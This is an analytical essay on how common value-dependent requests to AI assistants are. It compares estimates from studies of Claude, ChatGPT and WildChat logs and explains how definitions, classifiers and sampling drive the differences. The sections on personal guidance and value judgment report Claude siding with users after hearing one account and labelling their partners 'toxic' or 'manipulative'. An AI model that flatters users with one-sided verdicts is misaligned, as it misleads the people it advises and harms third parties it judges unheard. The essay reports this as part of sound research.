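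Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, which they acknowledge as a limitation. It is a fairly serious one for a category like this, because careful reviewers might disagree. The instructions class a request for a financial report as "mostly objective", for example, but a reviewer might doubt that label if the user also wants advice on what to emphasise for investors. If careful reviewers would split over one conversation in ten, the filter has no settled answer to match in those conversations, and an accuracy of 97.8 per cent means less than it appears to.

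Even a perfect score would show only that Haiku applied the four levels as the reviewers would have, not that levels 3 and 4 identify requests that depend on values.

### Judgment without values

Huang and colleagues write in their paper that "not all subjective interactions involve values". But a reader of Anthropic's announcement of the study could easily conclude that the 44 per cent all do, because the announcement describes the discarded conversations as "purely factual or otherwise unlikely to include values".

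One question listed at level 3 is how a team should structure its microservices, the small programs that make up a larger application. The answer takes expertise and depends on the team's circumstances, and no standard can prove it right in advance. But the request leaves out facts, such as the team's traffic, budget and staff, and two teams that matched on these would mostly want the same advice, even if socialists ran one and libertarians ran the other.

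Huang and colleagues also ran a few conversations from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, through their prompts as illustrations. In one, a user who sells artificial products asks for a shorter title for a fake pudding cake, with no numbers or repeated words, that is easy to find through search engines. The filter classified the request as subjective. Many titles would satisfy the user, and choosing one takes judgment, but two sellers who gave these instructions would be happy with much the same title whatever else they cared about.

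Fiction passes the filter in the same way. The instructions include no examples of creative writing, but a short story can't be verified against a definitive standard, and Huang and colleagues found that writing fiction was one of the broad tasks in the subjective sample. Readers who prefer different stories more often differ in taste than in values.

The filter also doesn't check whether users have already said what matters to them. In another WildChat conversation, a user demands proof that trading foreign currencies is forbidden under Islamic law. After a noncommittal reply, the user insists that it is forbidden and asks for a trustworthy piece of writing about it. This conversation is about values and passes the filter too, but the user's religious convictions are plain from the text and largely settle what kind of answer they want.

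These cases all suggest that 44 per cent is too high as a measure of requests that depend on unstated values, but it is not a strict upper limit, because the filter can also miss some. Questions about the symptoms of diabetes are at level 2, and a question about whether a supplement is safe would probably be there too, although the right answer can depend on which mistake the user fears more. The announcement opens with a parent who wants tips on looking after a new baby, where the reply could emphasise caution or convenience. Haiku could reasonably have classed that request as established medical knowledge and excluded it.

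### Subjective conversations with no stated value

The study also measured how often users left their values unstated, which brings the estimate closer to the definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the subjective conversations and listed the values that users stated. Partly to protect privacy, its instructions were to record only what users said directly about their beliefs, preferences or intentions. Requests for technical help or facts did not count, even on subjects where values matter, and neither did pasted text that someone else had written. Under these rules, users stated no value in 54.9 per cent of the subjective conversations.

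Multiplying the two shares gives

0.440 × 0.549 ≈ 0.242,

so about 24 per cent of all the sampled conversations, or roughly 169,000 of the 700,000, were subjective and contained no stated user value. Huang and colleagues don't report this figure themselves. It is the closest their data come to the share of value-underdetermined requests, because it combines a rough stand-in for "the best answer depends on values" with a rough stand-in for "the request does not say which".

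How rough these are is easier to see if the traffic is divided into three groups. Besides the 24.2 per cent, another 19.8 per cent of conversations were subjective and did contain a stated value, and 56.0 per cent were objective. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of these groups, in that order, in which the best answer really does depend on values that the user left unstated. The true prevalence among conversations is then

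0.242*a* + 0.198*b* + 0.560*c*.

Taking 24 per cent as the answer assumes that *a* is 1 and that *b* and *c* are both zero. None of those assumptions is plausible. Nobody has measured the three shares, but if, for illustration, *a* were a third, *b* a tenth and *c* a fiftieth, the prevalence would be about 11 per cent. If *a* and *b* were each a half and *c* a tenth, it would be about 28 per cent.

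The main reason to think 24 per cent is too high is that *a* must be well below 1. A user who asks how to scale a database typically states no values, because none are needed. When Sonnet classified Claude's responses to users' values, it found no clear user values in 70.3 per cent of subjective conversations about software development, compared with 12.1 per cent of those about creative writing. Software requests therefore probably make up a good part of the 24 per cent, and most of them depend on facts and technical judgment.

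Users can also make their values clear without stating them. In the same classification of Claude's responses, Sonnet was told to consider what the user "expresses or strongly implies", a looser instruction than the one for listing stated values. Under this instruction, it found no user values in 35.7 per cent of the subjective conversations. The share of all conversations that were subjective and had no user values therefore falls from 24 per cent to about 16 per cent, solely because the instructions differ.

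Claude 3 Opus's conversations were subjective much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but Sonnet found no user values in only 19.1 per cent of the subjective ones. On the looser measure, that is about 12 per cent of all Opus conversations, compared with 16 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People who ask for essays and stories apparently reveal more of what they care about than people who ask for code, so the share of subjective conversations is a poor guide to how often values go unstated.

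The 24 per cent figure could also be too low, because many of the values that users stated have little to do with the choice they faced. The most common was authenticity, in 3.8 per cent of the subjective conversations, followed by efficiency (2.6 per cent) and clarity (2.2 per cent). Authenticity came up most in marketing content, fiction and materials for advancing a career. Someone who wants career advice and a cover letter that sounds authentic has stated a value, so the conversation isn't counted in the 24 per cent, even though the assistant still doesn't know whether this person would give up salary for more interesting work. The request to shorten a product title is rightly left out too, because the user asked for clarity and conciseness.

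Timing causes a similar problem. Huang and colleagues say their method doesn't capture whether the user or the assistant expressed values first. Suppose a student asks which of two jobs to take, receives an answer built around financial security, and replies that they care more about doing something worthwhile. The original question depended on a value the student hadn't stated, and the unsuitable answer prompted them to state it. In the data, this appears only as a conversation with a stated user value.

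Finally, *c* is unlikely to be zero, and the objective group is the largest of the three. If one in twenty objective conversations were like the supplement question, that would add 2.8 points. The 24 per cent figure is probably too high, since so much of the subjective sample seems to be technical work and writing, but the data don't rule out that it is too low.

### Values in the replies

Users stated no value in more than half of the subjective conversations, while Claude's replies showed no value in only 1.4 per cent of them. Sonnet found an average of 4.0 values per conversation in Claude's replies and 1.48 in what users wrote. These figures do not necessarily mean that Claude supplies its own values whenever users state none.

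Most of the gap comes from different counting rules. Users' values counted only if stated explicitly, whereas Sonnet also recorded values that Claude's replies merely demonstrated. Helping users get what they wanted could demonstrate a value, so nearly any competent reply would show at least one. In the conversation about the fake pudding cake, the assistant does little but supply shorter titles, and Sonnet recorded helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When Huang and colleagues ran a version of the prompt limited to values the assistant stated outright, the result for the same conversation was "none".

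Anthropic's researchers considered leaving out the helpfulness that people expect of any assistant, but kept it because it accounts for so many of the values expressed in the replies. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the subjective conversations. The researchers warn that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it.

When users stated no values, Claude's replies most often showed helpfulness. This was the most common combination of user and assistant values, found in 15.4 per cent of the subjective conversations. Professionalism, transparency, thoroughness and clarity came next. Almost everyone wants a professional and clear reply, so values like these rarely make the best answer differ between users. Replies also showed responsibility without a stated user value in 1.8 per cent of the subjective conversations, and pragmatism in 1.6 per cent. People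 do disagree about how much weight these two values deserve, and a student choosing between a safe job and a risky one could get quite different advice depending on which value shaped the reply.

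## How common are requests for advice, guidance and help with value conflicts?

Anthropic's 44 per cent covers any conversation that requires substantial judgment. Some researchers have instead counted requests for advice, where the user's values are more likely to change the answer, and found much lower figures. Personal guidance makes up about 6 per cent of conversations in one study of Claude, and advice with a visible conflict between values makes up about 0.25 per cent of requests in a log of ChatGPT use.

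### Personal guidance on Claude.ai

The 6 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or 5.9 per cent, as requests for personal guidance.

Anthropic counted a conversation as personal guidance if someone asked what they specifically should do in their personal life, typically in a question starting "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?" It excluded requests for objective information and general opinions. "Should I become a vegetarian?" would therefore count, but "Is it wrong to eat meat?" probably wouldn't, although the answers to both may depend on the same values.

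The researchers sorted the guidance conversations into nine domains, four of which account for 76 per cent of the conversations. The right-hand column below shows each domain's share multiplied by 5.9 per cent.

| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Approximate share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Professional and career | 26% | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
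| Personal finance | 11% | 0.6% |
| Everything else, including parenting, legal matters, personal development, ethics and spirituality | 24% | 1.4% |

Each conversation was classified by its most prominent topic, so the ethics category probably misses many ethical questions. For example, a question about whether to report a dishonest colleague could easily be classified under careers.

The definition is based on what the user asks for, whether or not the answer depends on values. Anthropic found many high-stakes questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. A question about a safe dose and a question about which of two treatments to choose could both count as health guidance. The safe dose depends on facts such as the patient's weight and other medicines, but the choice of treatment can also depend on whether the patient would accept side effects for a better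 chance of recovery.

Relationship questions often lack facts as well, most obviously the other person's side of the story. The researchers describe a common failing in which Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The user's values may matter too, for instance in deciding how much bad behaviour to forgive, but the study didn't measure how often users had already made those values clear.

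Some value-underdetermined requests also fall outside the 6 per cent. When a user asks Claude to write a resignation letter, Claude has to balance candour against keeping on good terms with the employer, even though the user hasn't asked whether to resign. The definition also excludes a charity's question about which of two projects to fund, because that isn't a decision about someone's personal life.

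If Anthropic's filter for unique users kept one conversation per person, somebody who asks Claude for code fifty times a week counts the same as somebody who asks one question about their marriage. The 6 per cent is then closer to a share of users than a share of conversations, and if heavy users mostly write code, personal guidance makes up less than 6 per cent of all conversations. The announcement's introduction gives the 6 per cent as a share of the full sample of a million, but the 37,657 guidance conversations are 5.9 per cent of the filtered sample and would be only 3.8 per cent of a million.

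### Conflicts between values in WildChat

A request for advice is more likely to be value-underdetermined when it involves a conflict between values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) counted such conflicts in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, while developing a way to adapt an assistant's advice to each user's values. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out the requests for advice from 10,000 English first messages in WildChat conversations.

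GPT-4o-mini also scored how relevant each request was to 19 values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include achievement, security and tradition. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motivations and distant ones tend to conflict. He divides the circle into four groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement (such as status and achievement) and self-transcendence (such as care for others).

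Let *r*ᵥ be the score for value *v*, which is 0 if the value is absent, 0.5 if it is somewhat relevant and 1 if it is central, and let *g*(*v*) be the group that *v* belongs to. A request contains a value conflict if there are two values, *v* and *w*, such that

*r*ᵥ = *r*_w = 1 and *g*(*v*) ≠ *g*(*w*).

A question about leaving a secure job for more independent work would meet this rule if GPT-4o-mini scored both security and independence as central, because security is a conservation value and independence is an openness-to-change value.

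Of the 10,000 requests, 92 sought advice (0.92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.13 per cent). Of those 92, 23 contained a value conflict (25 per cent, with an interval of 17.3 to 34.7 per cent). Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't report the overall share, but it follows directly:

23 / 10,000 = 0.23 per cent.

The Wilson method, which reproduces both published intervals, gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.34 per cent for this share. This interval accounts only for the uncertainty from drawing a sample of 10,000, not for mistakes by GPT-4o-mini or any difference between WildChat's users and other people.

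The researchers call their estimate "intentionally conservative" because they looked for conflicts only in requests for advice and in the first message. Conflicts can also arise when people ask for a plan, a piece of writing or information, or later in a conversation. The researchers left these cases out because detecting them would need a separate method.

The restriction to advice could make a large difference, because it excludes 9,908 of the 10,000 requests, and nobody has measured how many of those contain a value conflict. If one in 200 did, that would add about 50 cases and raise the overall share from 0.23 to about 0.7 per cent.

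Poole and Jahanbakhsh's count of advice requests may be low. In Jiang and colleagues' Infinity-Chat, which also comes from WildChat, about 3 per cent of the queries GPT-4o sorted as open or closed are labelled personal advice, more than three times their share. The two samples were filtered differently, but both consist of short English exchanges or opening messages from the same log, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the classifiers counted as advice.

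Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule can also overcount value conflicts. Neighbouring groups on Schwartz's circle are partly compatible, so two central values from different groups don't always conflict. For example, someone who wants to start a business may care about independence and achievement, which belong to different groups, and both could be reasons to go ahead.

On the other hand, the rule misses conflicts between values in the same group. Schwartz puts care for people close to us and concern for everyone's welfare together under self-transcendence. If a user can't decide whether to lend money to a brother or give it to famine relief, those two values alone would therefore not make the request count. The rule also excludes requests with only one central value, even if users who care about it to different degrees need different answers.

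The researchers chose advice partly because people who ask for it often state their competing priorities. For example, a user might say they want to stay near their ageing parents but have been offered an ideal job abroad. The request includes both values, but it is still value-underdetermined because the user hasn't said which matters more. A user who asks only "Should I take the job?" leaves out more, but the classifier could find the conflict harder to recognise because the text mentions no values.

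If the 25 per cent rate also held for the conversations Anthropic counted as personal guidance, those with a value conflict would make up about 1.5 per cent of the filtered Claude sample. The interval around 25 per cent gives a range of 1 to 2 per cent. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from 92 opening messages to ChatGPT, while Anthropic counted whole conversations with Claude. Still, it suggests that the 0.23 per cent figure is so small in large part because advice makes up a low share of WildChat.

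### Ethical questions in the same log

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat for everyday ethical questions to test whether assistants mention religion when it might be useful. They kept questions that did not mention religion but where many people would expect it in an answer, such as "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" and "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?"

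| Stage | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Starting log | WildChat's public release without toxic conversations | 837,989 conversations |
| Extraction | Rules that look for question marks, question words and similar signs in many languages | About 1.2 million possible questions |
| First filter | Qwen 3.5, a language model, marks each one "keep", "borderline" or "discard" | About 4,500 |
| Second filter | GPT-5 checks them again, adds any missing context and translates them into English | About 1,100 |
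| Manual review | Researchers remove repeated, unclear and poor questions | 205 |
| Final benchmark | Researchers select questions where models' answers differ most from people's expectations | 109 |

The first filter kept about 0.4 per cent of the possible questions, and the second left about 0.09 per cent. These percentages do not show how often people ask ethical questions, because the extraction rules were deliberately loose. Many of the 1.2 million items were copied text or minor questions about a task, and one conversation could supply several items.

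The filters were also much stricter than a search for ethical questions needs to be. Qwen was instructed to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion, spirituality or "ultimate-belief frameworks", and to discard requests for practical advice without a deep moral or existential side. A question about changing careers would probably be excluded, as would any question that used religious language, even if it asked for help with a serious moral choice.

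Some questions that passed don't clearly depend on the user's values either. Qwen's instructions list "What happens after death?" as an example of a question to keep. People disagree about the answer mainly because they disagree about what is true, and two people with the same values could still answer it differently.

We can learn even less about prevalence from the last two stages. Wingate and colleagues removed near-duplicates by hand, so if fifty people had asked how to find meaning in life, the benchmark might contain the question once. They then added 138 questions from religious and academic contributors and asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they would expect religion in an answer. They kept the 150 questions where these expectations differed most from the models' behaviour, 109 of which came from WildChat. These numbers show how hard the researchers had to search for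 suitable test questions, but they can't be used as a lower limit on how common value-underdetermined requests are, because the researchers weren't searching for such requests.

### Asking, doing and expressing

The largest studies of how people use assistants classify messages by purpose. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated collection of ChatGPT usage statistics, uses three categories. In Asking messages, users seek information or clarification. In Doing messages, they want ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. In Expressing messages, they share views or feelings without seeking information or action.

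OpenAI's fuller definition from February (OpenAI, 2026) includes advice under Asking, which covers messages meant to help users "be better informed or make better decisions". "What's the capital of France?" and "Should I change careers?" therefore both count as Asking. The Asking share can't show how many questions depend on values, even if OpenAI classifies every message correctly.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Asking was the largest category outside work in the second quarter of 2026. People were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. Overall, 49 per cent of use was Asking and 40 per cent was Doing, according to 2025 figures from OpenAI's researchers reported by Sherwood News, which leaves about 11 per cent for Expressing. All these figures cover accounts that individuals usually manage themselves, so they leave out much business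 use.

The share of requests that raise value questions could be higher than 49 per cent, because the Doing category contains some as well. One example is a request to draft a message ending a relationship. People disagree about how much kindness should soften the truth, so a good draft for one user could be wrong for another.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same three categories to 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants did paid tasks through a crowdsourcing site and donated their full ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Asking, which they define as "seeking information or decision support", was the largest category in every country throughout the period. Expressing grew from a few per cent to roughly a fifth of conversations.

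That last figure is probably much too high. When one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35 per cent of those that the classifier had called Expressing really were, while the classifier found 78 per cent of the true cases. If these rates applied to the final period, a measured share of 20 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 9 per cent:

0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 0.09.

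One of the researchers read 100 conversations labelled Expressing from each country, and nearly all of them also contained a request for information, advice or a task. For instance, a student in Pakistan asked during an exam period whether working only near deadlines was "practically good or bad". The answer depends on both how the student's work turns out and how much they mind the stress. A question like this could be labelled Asking or Expressing, depending on how much the user says about themselves.

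Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the Expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points between people's first three active months and their last three. Users may be giving assistants more personal context, which could make their values easier to infer. But personal context can also supply facts rather than values, as when someone lists symptoms before asking about a medicine, so the increase doesn't show that value-underdetermined requests have become rarer.

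Topic labels have similar limits. Practical Guidance was the largest topic in the four countries, with 28.8 per cent of conversations, followed by Seeking Information with 22.0 per cent. The researchers point out that Practical Guidance doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. Classifications by purpose are a better guide to where to look for requests that depend on values. Personal use made up between 55 and 64 per cent of conversations in each country, so a study limited to professional tasks would miss most conversations.

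### How often the assistant makes the value judgment

A request can depend on unstated values without the assistant choosing those values for the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that an assistant might weaken people's ability to judge and act for themselves. One of their measures, "value judgment distortion potential", counts conversations in which users delegate moral judgments, or their understanding of their own values, to the assistant.

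The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Description | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives | About 98% |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask for the assistant's opinion on values but keep their authority | About 1 in 70 (1.4%) |
| Moderate | Users regularly rely on the assistant for judgments of right and wrong | About 1 in 210 (0.5%) |
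| Severe | Users systematically hand over their moral judgment | About 1 in 2,100 (0.05%) |

The moderate and severe levels together contain 7,883 conversations, or 0.53 per cent. In these conversations, Claude most often judged somebody's character, told users what to do or declared an action right or wrong. The people it judged were usually in the user's life, such as a partner it called "toxic" or "manipulative". Nearly all users had asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and few disputed the answer.

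The 0.53 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often Claude fills in an unstated value, because the levels depend heavily on how often a user hands over judgment. Suppose a student asks once which of two jobs to take, and Claude puts financial security first and recommends the safer one. Claude has supplied the deciding value, but the conversation would probably be classed as mild or none.

In some of the 7,883 conversations, Claude may instead have lacked facts. Whether a partner is manipulative depends partly on what the partner did and why, and Claude had only the user's description of that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a judgment of character can distort someone's view of reality, their values or both.

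Classifier errors could also have shifted the rates. A first screening step, which removed conversations such as purely technical ones, kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the study's measures. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the conversations that remained, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. This is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because it accepts a rating of mild for a conversation that a human rated moderate.

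Sharma and colleagues call this distortion *potential* because a transcript rarely reveals the user's authentic values. In the December sample, they found no cases where a user clearly adopted a value judgment that was not their own. Their method could detect this only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so it would miss people who changed their minds without noticing or regretted the advice after the conversation ended.

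User ratings are also an unreliable sign of value judgment distortion. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average only where the conversation contained signs, such as regret, that the distortion had actually happened.

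## Why do the estimates range from under 1 per cent to three quarters?

The lowest and highest of the main estimates, 0.23 per cent and 75 per cent, both describe English messages in WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT conversations, so the gap can't be mainly due to different people asking for different things. Most of it comes from what the researchers chose to count. The unit they counted and the conversations they kept also matter, but much less.

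| Estimate | What it counts | Population | Unit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% (Poole and Jahanbakhsh) | Requests for advice with a value conflict | English WildChat conversations | Opening message | Published 2026 |
| 0.9% (Poole and Jahanbakhsh) | All requests for advice | The same | Opening message | Published 2026 |
| 6% (Anthropic) | Requests for personal guidance | Claude.ai | Conversation, after a filter for unique users | March–April 2026 |
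| 18.7% (Malaviya and colleagues) | Queries whose answer rests on opinions or personal values | Five test datasets | Query | Published 2024 |
| 24% (from Huang and colleagues' results) | Subjective conversations in which the user stated no value | Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans | Conversation | February 2025 |
| 44% (Huang and colleagues) | All subjective conversations | The same | Conversation | February 2025 |
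| 75% (Jiang and colleagues) | Open-ended queries | Short English WildChat conversations with one exchange | Query | Published 2025 |

### Which categories contain others

The table has only two pairs of estimates in which one category includes the other. Requests for advice include those with a value conflict, and subjective conversations include those without a stated value. The two figures in each pair come from the same sample, so they differ only because the definitions differ.

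The other categories overlap only partly. Most requests for personal guidance would probably pass Anthropic's filter for subjective conversations, but a question about a safe dose of medicine might not. Subjective queries aren't a subset of open-ended ones either, since a question like "best team in the league" can be both subjective and closed-ended. The 18.7 per cent therefore can't be read as the part of the open-ended queries that involves values.

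The seven categories together may not cover every request that depends on unstated values. The question about whether a supplement is safe, for example, could fall outside all of them, so even the 75 per cent figure isn't a strict upper limit.

The lowest and highest estimates come from the same log, so changing the definition one step at a time shows how much each change adds. An intermediate step is the personal advice label in Jiang and colleagues' data, which covers about 3.1 per cent of the queries they sorted as open-ended or closed-ended.

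| Change | From | To | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all advice, with or without a value conflict | 0.23% | 0.92% | 4.0 times |
| Switch to Jiang and colleagues' sample and their personal advice label | 0.92% | 3.1% | 3.3 times |
| Count all open-ended queries, whether or not they seek advice | 3.1% | 74.7% | 24 times |

The highest estimate is more than 300 times the lowest. Of the three steps between them, only the middle one changes the sample. Even if the change of sample explained all of that step, the other two together would still multiply the estimate by nearly a hundred.

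Smaller differences in wording also matter. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several companies' usage reports, Anthropic's June 2026 report on the economic uses of Claude listed guidance as the output of 11 per cent of conversations. That is almost twice the 6 per cent in the table, which Anthropic also reported in 2026. The two reports used different samples. The 6 per cent also covers only personal decisions, while guidance as a type of output could include advice to a manager about a contract.

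### Conversations or people

Suppose 80 users each have one conversation, in which they ask for guidance, and another 20 users each have 20 conversations about code. Only 80 of the 480 conversations, or 17 per cent, are about guidance, but 80 per cent of users asked for it. Both figures are correct, but the second is almost five times the first.

Real users use assistants for more than one purpose, so there are three quantities to distinguish. Suppose there are *N* users, and user *i* holds *n*ᵢ conversations, of which *g*ᵢ ask for guidance.

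- Share of conversations: Σ*g*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ
- Average user's share: (1/*N*) Σ(*g*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)
- Reach, the share of users with at least one such conversation: the number of users with *g*ᵢ ≥ 1, divided by *N*

In the example, reach equals the average user's share because nobody both programs and asks for guidance. If each of the 20 programmers also asked for guidance once, reach would rise to 100 per cent, but the share of conversations would rise only to 20 per cent and the average user's share to 81 per cent.

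Filtering for unique users doesn't fully convert a share of conversations into a share of users. In its guidance study, Anthropic applied the filter to a random sample of conversations, where a person with 20 conversations is much more likely to appear than a person with one. If researchers sampled a tenth of the 480 conversations in the example and kept one per user, they would expect to keep about 8 of the 80 guidance seekers and about 18 of the 20 programmers. Guidance would then make up about 31 per cent of the sample, compared with 17 per cent of all conversations and 80 per cent of all users.

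The figure also depends on how conversations are sampled. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) used at most 20 conversations per user and excluded users with fewer than five. These rules are sensible for a study of people's habits, but in the example they would remove every guidance seeker and reduce the figure to zero.

The counting unit probably has a modest effect on Anthropic's 6 per cent. The filter removed about 361,000 of the million sampled conversations. If none of these included a request for guidance, the share in the full million would be 3.8 per cent. If such requests were twice as common in them as in the remaining conversations, it would be 8.0 per cent. The counting unit could plausibly move this estimate by about a third in either direction, far less than the definitions do.

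The unit matters far more to anyone who wants to know how many people are affected, and none of the seven figures measures reach. A rough ceiling is easy to work out. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* studies an opt-in panel of ChatGPT users in the United States, and its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations over twelve months, or about 52 each. If a share *p* of conversations are of some kind, and they are spread evenly over people who each hold 52 conversations a year, the share of people with at least one is

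1 − (1 − *p*)⁵².

With *p* at 6 per cent, this comes to 96 per cent of people, and with *p* at 0.23 per cent, it is still 11 per cent. The true figures would be lower, because some people ask for guidance repeatedly while others never do. But many users could still make this kind of request each year, even if it accounts for a tiny share of messages.

### Whose conversations count

Three of the seven estimates rely on WildChat, which has an unusual set of users. *WildChat* (2024) describes offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations collected. The offer would have appealed most to people who wanted to use the models heavily without paying, and less to anyone with something private to discuss.

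A small number of WildChat users used it very heavily. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compares WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, identified 3,099 internet addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the log and an average of about 218 per address. Many of these conversations looked like templates that a program had filled in and sent automatically. The researchers removed all the conversations from these addresses, which left 2.52 million. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that nearly 95 per cent of WildChat users had only one conversation. A count of WildChat conversations therefore over-represents heavy users. Both findings are approximate, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

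Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of over 500,000 English WildChat conversations involve fiction, and that a small group of heavy users dominates these conversations. One user revised the same story, about a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage, in more than 30 conversations. An analyst who counts queries gives this user's taste in stories more than thirty times the weight of someone else's single question about whether to leave a job.

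Creative writing makes up 58 per cent of the open-ended queries in Jiang and colleagues' data. Removing all of it would leave about 10,950 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones, reducing the open-ended share from 75 to 55 per cent. At the low end, if a third of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's messages asked for fiction and none of those sought advice, removing them would raise the estimate from 0.23 to about 0.35 per cent. These changes matter to anyone quoting the 75 per cent figure, but the two estimates would still be about 160-fold apart. Removing all the fiction would also go too far, since ordinary users ask for stories too.

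WildChat also includes work as well as recreation. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and found that most were related to work, with translation the most frequent topic. By contrast, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* cites OpenAI's finding that more than 70 per cent of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. Part of the difference is that Ma and colleagues count academic activity as work. Still, WildChat's bias seems to vary by country, so no single correction would fix it.

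Company logs are also biased, because companies have different customers. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, describes OpenAI data in which coding help accounts for only 4.6 per cent of ChatGPT requests. The categories aren't identical, but the difference is large enough to affect any estimate carried over from one product to the other.

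A different mix of users might raise Huang and colleagues' estimate of 44 per cent by up to half, assuming that people's non-technical conversations are much the same on Claude and ChatGPT. Suppose that 35 per cent of Claude conversations were technical in 2025 as well, and that none of those were subjective. The subjective conversations would then all come from the remaining 65 per cent of traffic and make up about 68 per cent of it. If technical conversations were only 5 per cent of the total, as on ChatGPT, the overall figure would rise to 64 per cent. The true shift would be smaller, because some technical conversations, such as those about how to design an application, do pass the filter for subjective conversations.

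The mix of requests also changes over time. Writing fell from 34 to 21 per cent of ChatGPT requests in a little over two years, according to Rijo's article, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1 per cent. An estimate from 2023 logs may therefore be out of date even if the researchers made no mistakes.

### Conversations that people publish

Public data also comes from links that users create to show a conversation to others. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for these links and collected 142,808 conversations from five assistants. People decided to share them only afterwards, so they probably weren't writing with researchers in mind, whereas WildChat's users had agreed in advance to let researchers collect everything they wrote.

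A conversation gets into ShareChat only if the user chose to publish it and the archive recorded the link. People are presumably more willing to publish a clever answer about physics than a conversation about their debts or marriage. Practical guidance makes up 8.4 per cent of requests in ShareChat, averaged across the five assistants, compared with the 28.1 per cent for practical advice on ChatGPT. Some of that gap may come from the classifier, a small model that put 19 per cent of requests under "other" or "unknown". The sample is also very uneven, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

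ShareChat is a poor basis for estimating prevalence, but researchers could use it to see how often users say what they care about after a first answer misses the point. They can't learn this from Poole and Jahanbakhsh's opening messages. ShareChat's conversations average 4.62 turns, compared with 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older public collection, so users have more chances to add this information.

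### The AI Observatory

The AI Observatory, a public platform from August 2026, combines several collections of conversations in the hope of reducing their biases. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. The conversations took place between 2023 and 2025 and involved 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. That is about five conversations per user, so a few very heavy users could still have a large influence. Pooling also doesn't remove biases that all seven datasets share, such as the absence of people who never agree to be studied.

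The project reportedly also found that Anthropic's method would have excluded about 48 per cent of these conversations. Readers can't use this figure to correct any estimate in the table unless they know which rule it refers to, because Anthropic's studies exclude conversations for different reasons. Huang and colleagues dropped 56 per cent as objective but still counted them in the denominator of the 44 per cent. The guidance study dropped 36 per cent when it filtered for unique users, and it removed those conversations from the denominator.

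Only the second kind of exclusion can bias a prevalence estimate. If a study drops 48 per cent of conversations entirely and finds a share *p* among the rest, the share among all conversations is

0.52*p* + 0.48*q*,

where *q* is the share among those it dropped. With *p* at 6 per cent, the overall figure would be 3.1 per cent if the dropped conversations contained no guidance, and 8.9 per cent if they contained twice as much. An exclusion of this size is therefore harmless if the dropped conversations resemble the others, and even in the worst case it can't make an estimate more than about twice too high. It could make an estimate much too low, if the rule happened to remove the conversations that matter most.

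### Who gets to see the logs

The best way to settle such questions would be to apply the same definition to the same traffic under different rules, but outsiders mostly can't, because companies hold by far the most complete records. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, complained that AI companies gave researchers no information about how people ultimately used their products.

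Companies have since published a great deal. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), for example, analyses 15 million interactions with Google's AI products, about 600 times the number of conversations the AI Observatory has. The dispute is now mainly about who chooses the questions and who can check the answers. Anka Reuel, one of the Observatory's leaders, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports.

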